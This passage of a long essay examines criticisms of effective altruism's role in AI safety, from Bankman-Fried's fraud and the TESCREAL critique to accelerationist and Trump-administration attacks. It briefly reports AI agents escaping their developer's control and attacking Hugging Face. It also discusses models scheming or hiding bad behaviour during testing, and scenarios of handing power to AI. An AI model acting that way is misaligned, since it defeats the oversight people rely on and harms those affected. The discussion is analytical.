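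Rules against harm are also fragile when they rest mainly on a prediction that harmful shortcuts backfire. Someone unusually confident in his predictions, as Bankman-Fried was, will easily think he is the exception. A utilitarian can fairly answer that his fraud was a terrible bet even by utilitarian standards, since it robbed customers, left charities without promised grants and disgraced the causes he supported. But that answer depends on calculating well, and Bankman-Fried was in no position to check his own calculations.

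The philosophy may not have caused Bankman-Fried's crime. Many people commit fraud without any moral theory, and after the collapse he told the journalist Kelsey Piper that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. A single case is also weak evidence of how effective altruist ideas affect people in general.

The evidence about the movement's leaders is stronger. TIME reported in March 2023 that early Alameda employees had warned several of them about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. Its sources said that MacAskill and Beckstead had heard repeatedly that he was untrustworthy and refused to adopt normal business practices, and that Karnofsky had heard concerns too. In March 2022, when Musk asked MacAskill whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" None of the early employees had foreseen a fraud on this scale, and a law firm hired by Effective Ventures, the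 charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations, found no evidence that anyone there had known of it. The leaders seem to have missed a crime after ignoring signs of Bankman-Fried's bad character while he was becoming one of their largest donors, which fits Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest".

Like FTX, AI companies that build dangerous systems to prevent worse ones rely on their own calculation that the benefits outweigh the harms, and other people will suffer much of the loss if that calculation is wrong. The analogy is weaker for the companies' conduct, which is open and, for the most part, lawful.

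### Would a utilitarian hand the future to AI?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks the movement's ideas could lead to something worse than fraud. His essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026) is about total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing across all beings that can feel. On this view, if AI systems can feel, their wellbeing counts as much as ours. If they can also turn a given amount of energy into more happiness than people can, the greatest total comes from giving them nearly all resources. Philosophers call a being like this a utility monster. Hendrycks cites a paper in which Bostrom and Carl Shulman discuss a compromise that would leave humans 0.01 per cent of all resources.

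Hendrycks worries about how utilitarians at AI companies would choose between human control and a future with far more wellbeing. He doesn't accuse anyone of plotting to exterminate humanity, and he allows that perhaps none of them would endorse it. To use invented numbers, if a future under human control is worth 1, and handing power to AI systems has a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and a 10 per cent chance of one worth nothing, the expected values are 1 and 90. A strict maximiser would hand over power even if voters had decided against it. Hendrycks therefore calls utilitarianism in AI companies an "insider threat" and wants the government to block its influence.

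His argument about the theory is stronger than his evidence about people. He cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, but this is one person's impression. Much of his other evidence concerns who married or lived with whom at Anthropic. It shows that the company's leaders know effective altruists, but it shows very little about what those leaders would do with a superintelligence. He also quotes the researcher Tom Davidson as writing that human takeover might be worse than AI takeover, but acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human dictator.

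Utilitarians also have good replies. An AI that escapes human control won't necessarily maximise anyone's happiness, including its own, so they have as much reason as anybody to solve alignment first. Nobody knows whether AI systems feel anything. Many effective altruists also give some weight to several moral theories and wouldn't risk humanity's future on any one of them. An unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute impartiality, since slave owners would have found impartiality unwelcome too. Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, which weights our concern for others by how closely we are connected to them, but the theory could excuse favouring one's own nation or race. Still, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on an effective altruism forum, recommended his essay as well informed and told members to have an answer ready.

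Two months later, Mills (2026) reported a similar idea at Anthropic in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. People familiar with internal discussions said that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

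Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as writing that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" to become safer or more efficient. A strict utilitarian could not rule out that trade in every case, so if Amodei means "never", he is not a strict utilitarian. He distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

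Those remarks mostly fit his distinction, since they concern particular decisions and not government. The report about his employees is harder to assess because its sources are anonymous and it doesn't say how many people hold the view or why. Some may have given up. Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard that people across the industry expect machines to replace humans as the driving force of society. He said they agree because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball works for a competitor, but Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) reports a similar view from an employee of a large AI company, who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule and told her, "It's not my preferred outcome."

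People can reach that state of mind without any utilitarian premises. A handover also would not require anyone to decide on it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years humans will no longer understand finance, politics or science. If companies and governments automate one task after another, each for a good reason, Amodei's distinction between doing a job and governing could disappear even if everyone involved had sincerely promised to respect it.

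## The objection from AI ethics: whose harms count and who decides

Amodei says people should never sacrifice legitimacy for safety. Many AI ethics researchers reply that his industry never had much legitimacy, because a few companies and foundations chose which risks to take and which harms to prevent. They also say that an ugly ideology inspired the drive to build general-purpose AI, that the people who study its dangers mostly check each other's work, and that nobody authorised this group to decide for everyone else.

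### Seven movements in one acronym

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on racial bias in face-analysis software, lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. In 2024, she and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, published a paper on the "TESCREAL bundle" in the journal *First Monday*. Torres explained in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the two needed an acronym because the same people kept turning up in several movements. Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the extropian movement, shared offices with effective altruists and helped found longtermism.

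The letters stand for transhumanism (using technology to enhance human bodies and minds), extropianism (the first organised transhumanist movement), singularitarianism (the expectation that AI will improve itself far beyond human intelligence), cosmism (spreading through space and re-engineering the universe), rationalism (the LessWrong community's aim of learning to reason better), effective altruism and longtermism.

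Gebru and Torres trace this bundle to eugenics. Francis Galton and his followers wanted people with "desirable" traits to have more children and the "unfit" to have fewer. After genetic engineering arrived, a new generation hoped to improve people within a single lifetime. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres also point to the movements' shared visions of paradise and apocalypse, their preoccupation with IQ, and the billionaires who fund them.

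They accept that many people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental task a person can, don't hold these beliefs. But they think the beliefs drive the race to build it. They also think talk of extinction helps the companies present themselves as humanity's guardians while harming people now. Gebru gives the example of Kenyan workers who filtered disturbing text for ChatGPT. One said five months of this work had damaged his mind so badly that he lost his family.

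In the best-known rebuttal, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan concedes that the label describes something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks delay would kill people whom AI could save. Yet both expect AI to determine the future and think minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan's objection is that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

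Brennan adds that the movement's most shocking ideas are mostly thought experiments, which are common in moral philosophy, and that hardly anyone acts on them. The real disagreement is about facts, since anyone who expects AI to kill everybody within 30 years will prioritize preventing that, whether or not they are a longtermist. Torres has also called for a complete halt to technological innovation, which Brennan thinks would demand far more of people alive today than longtermists do.

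Brennan is right that the genealogy proves little. Galton also developed the idea of statistical correlation, which researchers now use to detect discrimination. Fear of uncontrollable machines has other sources. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned of "the dominance of the machine". Gebru herself told the Truthdig audience that people in the acronym's last few movements needn't be transhumanists. The label also fits both Yudkowsky and Andreessen, so it can't be used to predict whether someone will try to speed AI up or stop it.

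Torres replies that the two camps want the same future and disagree only about how likely AI is to kill everyone first. That is true of some of their members, but the disagreement matters a great deal to people outside the camps.

The claim about overlapping people and money is better supported. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel through this circle. Gebru and Torres also have some evidence for their charge of prejudice. They quote several leading figures who cite Charles Murray, a writer notorious for his claims about race and IQ, and in January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to an extropian mailing list in the 1990s. This evidence concerns particular people and doesn't show that prejudice motivates the companies.

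### Can anyone test a machine that does everything?

Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on history. Engineers test a product against its purpose. A system meant to do any task has no defined purpose, so nobody can design tests to establish what people should and shouldn't use it for.

By a standard statistical rule, if a system passes n tests without a failure, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate is probably below one in 1,000, which could still mean a million failures in a billion uses. The rule also requires the tests to be a random sample of how people will use the system. Developers of a program that reads chest X-rays can take such a sample from hospital records, but nobody can randomly sample everything that people will ask of a general-purpose AI.

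Some safety researchers agree that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose system. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, accepts this and adds that an advanced system might hide bad behaviour during testing. But he compares safety evaluations to drug trials, which can't cover every patient either but still make claims about a drug much easier to check.

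A defined purpose doesn't make a system safe. In 2019 researchers found that a program American hospitals used to select patients for extra care was overlooking many Black patients. It selected patients by predicting how much they would cost, and hospitals had been spending less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The program's narrow purpose did, however, give the researchers a clear standard for judging the results.

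Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead of AGI. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also rejects AGI as a goal, partly because researchers can't agree on what it is. Some people who fear that AI will cause human extinction have reached a similar conclusion. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues against building AGI or superintelligence and discusses what to build instead. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Max Tegmark. Gebru had dismissed Tegmark's call for a pause as another attempt by the people endangering the world to save it.

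This proposal would mean giving up much of what makes general-purpose AI useful. It also has the same problem as any other form of restraint, because a company that built only narrow tools would leave the development of general systems to its rivals. But it challenges Anthropic's claim that safety research needs frontier models, because much of that research is necessary only if somebody builds general systems.

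### A field that checks its own work

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, study how the AI safety community produces knowledge. They describe the community's practices at four sites. Their concept of an "epistemic culture" comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who developed it to describe how different sciences decide what they know.

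Online forums and career advisers recruit people and steer them towards jobs. Forecasters estimate when human-level AI will arrive, which gives newcomers a sense of how urgent the work is. Researchers then write papers on the problems these forecasts make urgent, and funders offer prizes for work on questions they consider important. In 2022, for example, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its views on AI.

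Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows debates on these forums. She decides she can do the most good by working on risks from AI, so she takes a job building large language models and spends her spare time reading the forums' papers on making them safer. Her friends, her moral aims and her evidence all come from the same community.

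They conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one community whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. The community's moral convictions are hard to separate from its factual claims, so outsiders need to understand the convictions to evaluate the claims. Its members now work across companies, universities and policy organisations, which is why its influence survived the collapse of FTX.

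Ahmed and colleagues' description is careful, but they chose not to examine other communities in depth. Most academic fields recruit students, award prizes and argue mainly among themselves. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Safety researchers collaborated within their own field 73.5 per cent of the time and ethics researchers 68.2 per cent, so by this measure safety is only slightly more closed than ethics.

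Roytburg and Miller also stress that the links between the fields depend on very few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of this concentration reflects the network's overall shape.

The safety field differs more in how it publishes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that many researchers post their findings on LessWrong or other sites without waiting for peer review. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked people outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary venues, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." A better reason is speed, since even a fast conference takes about three months, which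 is a long time in AI. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, so this criticism comes partly from inside the community it describes.

Insularity can distort research results. Transformer cites researchers who compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with 1970s research on ape language. The scientists who taught chimpanzees to sign often saw more meaning in the signs than was there. People who already fear rogue AI may likewise read too much into a model's odd behaviour.

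None of the ten AI alignment papers that Navaie examined cited an independent replication, an external audit or an outside team's attempt to disprove its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. He classified the papers alone, and with only ten in the sample, the true share citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent, which would still be low for a field trying to prevent a catastrophe.

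Inside the companies, the bias can instead favor claims about AI's benefits. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for these claims than for claims about AI's dangers. Outsiders weren't reliable judges either. Krueger says that most academics thought the alignment field was "very fringe" until quite recently, and many have since changed their minds.

A closed community can therefore be right about a danger that others ignore. But it may be wrong about how to respond, and its insularity is more worrying there. If the people who say that careful developers should build frontier AI also advise students on careers, fund the research and work for the developers, few people they talk to have a reason to tell them the plan is bad.

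### Who gave them a mandate?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk themselves, made this criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They objected that the field's leading approach combined the study of extinction with transhumanism, longtermism and a strong form of utilitarianism, views that few people hold. The leading definition of existential risk covers extinction, which almost everyone wants to avoid, but also a future in which humanity survives comfortably and never fulfils its technological potential. Whether such a future is a catastrophe is a moral question that a small group of experts has no special authority to answer.

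Cremer and Kemp also feared that people who believe the stakes are astronomical might justify dangerous remedies, such as mass surveillance. They wanted researchers to study threats to humanity separately from the ethics of an ideal future, to recruit more widely, and to let the public help decide what to do about the risks.

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, made a similar argument about AI. They argued that engineers can't make AI safe by themselves, because the dangers also depend on who controls a system, who uses it and what institutions surround it. For example, a model that perfectly obeyed its owner could still give that owner too much power.

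A small group chose which harms the AI companies' safety policies cover. Silva and Oduro (2026) point out in *Whose Safety?* that developers wrote these policies without consulting the public. Most of the policies require action when a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack or escape human control, but most don't require it when a model systematically disadvantages Black people seeking homes or jobs. The policies of NVIDIA and Cohere are partial exceptions.

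A reasonable defence of this choice is that voluntary policies do the most good where the law has gaps. When companies began writing these policies, many countries already had laws against discrimination in housing and employment, but hardly any had laws about losing control of AI. However, a court can punish discrimination only after someone detects it, and developers are well placed to look for it.

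Defenders can also reply that nobody needs a mandate to warn people or do research. That is true, and AI ethics researchers have no mandate either. But the reply is weaker for a funder whose money buys influence over a technology that affects everyone, as Open Philanthropy's did at OpenAI. It is weakest for a company that trains a model it considers potentially catastrophic, because the company imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it. The objection applies equally to companies with no interest in effective altruism, but those companies don't usually claim to be acting for humanity.

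Longtermists also reply that future people can't vote and that democracies neglect them. Democracies probably do neglect them, but future people didn't choose longtermists to represent them.

Companies can consult the public without giving it much power. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for how a chatbot should behave, and Anthropic trained an experimental model to follow them. Nobody asked the participants whether a company should build more powerful AI systems.

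### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The safety community's lack of a mandate matters more if its priorities displace everyone else's. In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Remarks by some prominent people make the fear of distraction understandable. Silva and Oduro quote Tegmark, who, when asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, said that once we're all extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies to *Nature* that a catastrophe on this scale deserves attention now, even if it is far from certain.

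Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter.

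The extinction stories made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was small and inconsistent:

| Experiment (2024) | Participants | Effect of extinction stories on ratings of immediate harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 3,000 in the US | Capability +0.18 (scale of 1–5) |
| May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood +0.36, impact −0.42 (scales of 1–10) |
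| June | 4,800 in the US | Capability +0.12 (scale of 1–5); likelihood +0.07, impact +0.11 (scales of 1–10) |

After correcting for testing many hypotheses, Hoes and Gilardi found clear evidence only for the first of these effects, which is the opposite of distraction. The fall in perceived impact in May narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and didn't recur in the larger June experiment. People in every June group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

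This is good evidence that a few frightening articles don't make readers indifferent to bias or job losses, but it isn't evidence about the effect of years of such coverage. We can also infer little from it about money or political attention, because a person can worry more about two problems at once, but a ministry can't spend the same £10 million on both. Officials also listen to experts and lobbyists, whose priorities may differ greatly from the public's.

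Lazar and Nelson noted that in 2023 the British government put £100 million into a new taskforce on advanced AI while large technology companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. This looks like a diversion of resources from present harms, but the funding and the cuts may have been unrelated. To show diversion, one would need evidence that the government would otherwise have spent the money on present harms, or that the companies would otherwise have kept those teams.

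The number of research papers on a subject is a rough measure of experts' attention to it. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. But ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, and their share rose from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent. Safety research therefore didn't grow by shrinking ethics research overall, although ethics research might have grown faster without it.

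The same data support the complaint about whose harms count. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions assigned most work on social bias to ethics, which explains part of the gap. They also found only 28 safety papers on controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Most of the rest covered understanding how models work, attacking them to find weaknesses or training them to behave better. These methods could help with both present and future harms, so the two fields have less reason to compete than their public quarrel suggests.

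Campaigners who fear extinction also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages emphasised nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises the movement for raising the alarm before it had built a broad coalition.

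### Attempts to join the two fields

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose to end the quarrel by counting any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems as AI safety. Work on bias and privacy would then belong to the field as fully as work on loss of control, and funders would compare projects on their merits. This would remove an arbitrary boundary, but people would still disagree about how to weigh definite harm to thousands of people against a small chance of killing billions.

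The distinction between present and future harms is already less clear. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they harmed a real organisation by escaping their developer's control. An ethics researcher could ask who was accountable to the victim, and a safety researcher could ask why the agents had misbehaved, but preventing another such attack would require answers to both questions.

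Roytburg and Miller suggest that AI safety and AI ethics should share conferences, with reviewers from both fields, and borrow each other's methods. Safety researchers' tools for looking inside a model could help auditors learn why it discriminates. Ethics researchers know how to involve affected people in a system's design, which could help alignment researchers decide whose values to align it with. Roytburg and Miller also propose tests in which a model has to resist malicious users and treat different groups fairly at the same time.

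Such tests could catch problems that each field misses alone. Silva and Oduro cite several papers showing that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models harmless, can penalise speakers of African American English. The papers present this as an ethical problem, although safety measures caused it. A developer that tested only whether its filter blocked abuse would have missed the problem.

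## The objection from accelerationists and the Trump administration

Many AI ethics researchers think effective altruists worry about the wrong harms, but accelerationists think the worrying itself causes harm. They see someone who slows AI down to protect humanity as another of Merton's well-meaning actors, who in this case harms the people that faster technology would have saved.

In 2022 a few pseudonymous writers on Twitter called their version of this view "effective accelerationism", a play on effective altruism. They consider the risk of extinction negligible, and they expect that if the danger did prove real, many AI systems competing in a free market would contain it better than a government could. The best-known advocate of similar ideas is Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

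### Lives lost to delay

In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, Andreessen wrote that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, and that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called such preventable deaths "a form of murder", in a passage that TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* reproduces.

Calling this "murder" ignores the difference between killing someone and not yet having invented their cure, but the rest of the argument is serious. Regulators have more reason to fear approving a harmful drug than delaying a good one, because they have to face the harmful drug's victims, while nobody can name the patients who died waiting for the good one. Amodei also accepts the medical premise, and predicted in 2024 that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten.

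A rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If mature AI medicine would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay costs 6 million lives. With 8 billion people alive, the delay saves as many lives as it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by:

6 million / 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points

Someone who puts the total risk below 0.075 per cent should reject a year's delay even if it removed all of the danger. But at a risk of about 10 per cent, which is roughly Hubinger's estimate, the delay is worth accepting if it removes a hundredth of the danger. Even if AI would prevent every death, the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay would rise only to 0.75 percentage points. Andreessen's conclusion therefore follows only if the risk is tiny or delay does little to reduce it.

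The calculation also assumes that slowing frontier AI by a year slows medicine by a year. This probably overstates the harm, because new drugs still have to go through clinical trials. Fortune (2023) doubted that anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end. That doubt was fair in 2023, but some politicians and campaigners have since proposed a ban on superintelligence that would presumably cover systems that could do medical research.

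*Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), from ITIF, a pro-innovation think tank in Washington, argues more soberly that a ban would halt scientific progress and weaken economic and national security. It recommends incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems instead. It also describes current AI systems as tools rather than autonomous threats, but seven months later OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

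### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's other main argument is that some supporters of caution stand to gain from it. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had the support of both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally and wanted the shops closed. Andreessen applied this to AI in June 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that his Baptists are the sincere campaigners who spread a "moral panic" and his bootleggers are those who take advantage of it. By this argument, even an entirely honest effective altruist could end up helping a cartel.

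In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen also questioned the motives of the "Baptists", his term for the apparent true believers in AI risk, because they offered no testable hypothesis and no way of knowing when AI was entering "a danger zone". Although nobody can safely test a prediction of extinction, people can test whether models deceive their developers or escape from their controls. Three months after the essay, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it tried to specify which capabilities would be dangerous.

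David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. This can happen through fixed compliance costs. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends half.

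There is evidence that well-intended rules can have this effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, the websites they studied cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15 per cent. The market for those suppliers became 17 per cent more concentrated, and Google gained share.

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, fears that rules motivated by fear will turn AI into an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). His criticism deserves some extra weight because an oligopoly that included Anthropic would make him richer.

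Whether a rule protects incumbents depends on its terms. When Altman suggested to the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models, critics had good reason to be suspicious, because a licence can keep newcomers out. California's 2025 transparency law, which Anthropic supported, places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Small rivals therefore avoid most of the compliance cost, whereas a company seeking a monopoly should want them to bear it. A slowdown that applied only to the leading companies would also help their rivals catch up.

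Open models are the hardest case. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses big companies of calling AI dangerous to block free, open-source competitors. If a law required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, a company that keeps its models on its own servers could comply easily, but one that lets people download them couldn't. Such a law would protect the incumbents' business, but someone who cared only about safety might also propose it.

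### China and the "vanguard"

According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), the Trump administration argues that the safety worldview associated with effective altruism would make America fall behind China. If Chinese developers were eight months behind and kept their pace, a year's pause in America alone would put them four months ahead. This is a strong argument against a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one against a three-month delay or an agreement that includes China. The administration hasn't always acted on this argument. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China more powerful AI chips than before, a trade Amodei had long opposed.

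Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, added a democratic objection in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, a Free Press essay published on 14 September 2026 (Sankar, 2026). He calls effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and describes overlapping institutions and wealthy backers who want to restrict ordinary Americans' access to AI. He also calls the movement the "Leninist vanguard of the algorithmic age", a reference to Lenin's belief that a small party of revolutionaries understood the future and could force others to obey. According to *'Attempted Coup'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Sankar presents Bankman-Fried as a warning of how the movement's language can hide self-interest.

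Much of this resembles the AI ethics researchers' objection that nobody gave the movement a mandate, but the remedies differ. Cremer and Kemp wanted the public to help decide which risks to accept, whereas Andreessen and Casado (2023), in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, want the free market to decide. A market gives customers a say, but not people who would bear the risk without buying anything.

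Sankar has commercial interests of his own. Palantir sells AI software to armies and companies, and he said in an interview that it still works with Anthropic and both frontier laboratories (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*). Restrictions on those laboratories' models could hurt Palantir's business.

### The campaign of September 2026

On the day Sankar's essay appeared, Trump called the warnings about AI part of a "sick conspiracy". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he grouped them with the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He then phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

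Other officials blamed effective altruism. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Forlini also quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had fallen out with Anthropic earlier in the year, on the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, reports that on 16 September an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, describes such posts as a campaign to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

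A memo then circulated in the White House. Its writer, an outside political adviser to Trump, claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. The memo also mentioned abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but didn't directly tie any of them to Dario Amodei.

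The memo exaggerates his role, since MacAskill and Ord founded the movement. But Anthropic's denials are also incomplete, because they omit Amodei's early pledge to give a tenth of his income and the donors who led the company's first two funding rounds. Amodei has insisted in interviews that he isn't a member, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, has said that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization".

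Blaming effective altruism also doesn't explain why Altman, Hassabis and Musk called for slower development that month, because none of them belongs to the movement. The campaign doesn't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. She thinks opposition to AI grew after the campaign began, though Coxon's resignation and the companies' own warnings were in the news at the same time, so the posts may have had little effect either way. The poll counts against Sankar's picture of a tiny vanguard imposing its fears on everyone else, but it doesn't show that 63 per cent want the policies that effective altruists fund.

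### Are the warnings a corporate scheme?

Coxon expected people to doubt him, and wrote in his resignation post, "This is not a marketing stunt" (quoted in Duncan, 2026, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*). Musk soon called the reaction to the post a "psy op" whose groundwork had been "prepared for a long time". *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes the theory behind such remarks, which is that frightening claims excite investors and alarm voters, the alarm leads to regulation, and the leading companies shape the regulation so that nobody can afford to compete with them.

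Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger long sympathetic to effective altruism, replied in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He begins with experts who have no tie to the big companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, and Bengio never worked for a frontier company. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, now runs an AI company and says he isn't worried. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left.

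People who fear AI may have been more willing to answer the survey, and some independent researchers rely on effective altruist grants. But the views of so many academics are very hard to explain by the share price of companies they don't work for.

Alexander then points out that the warnings predate the companies. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he debated the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, and a 62-page transcript survives. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, he said he feared an arms race in which developers would neglect safety and hoped they could learn to cooperate. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking, "How do we win?" In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI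 launched, Altman also described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

Alexander's last argument is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Trump unintentionally supported him by asking why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies. Anthropic's warnings also helped make it a target of the government shortly before its planned public share sale, and Curi and Caputo describe this targeting as a worry for investors.

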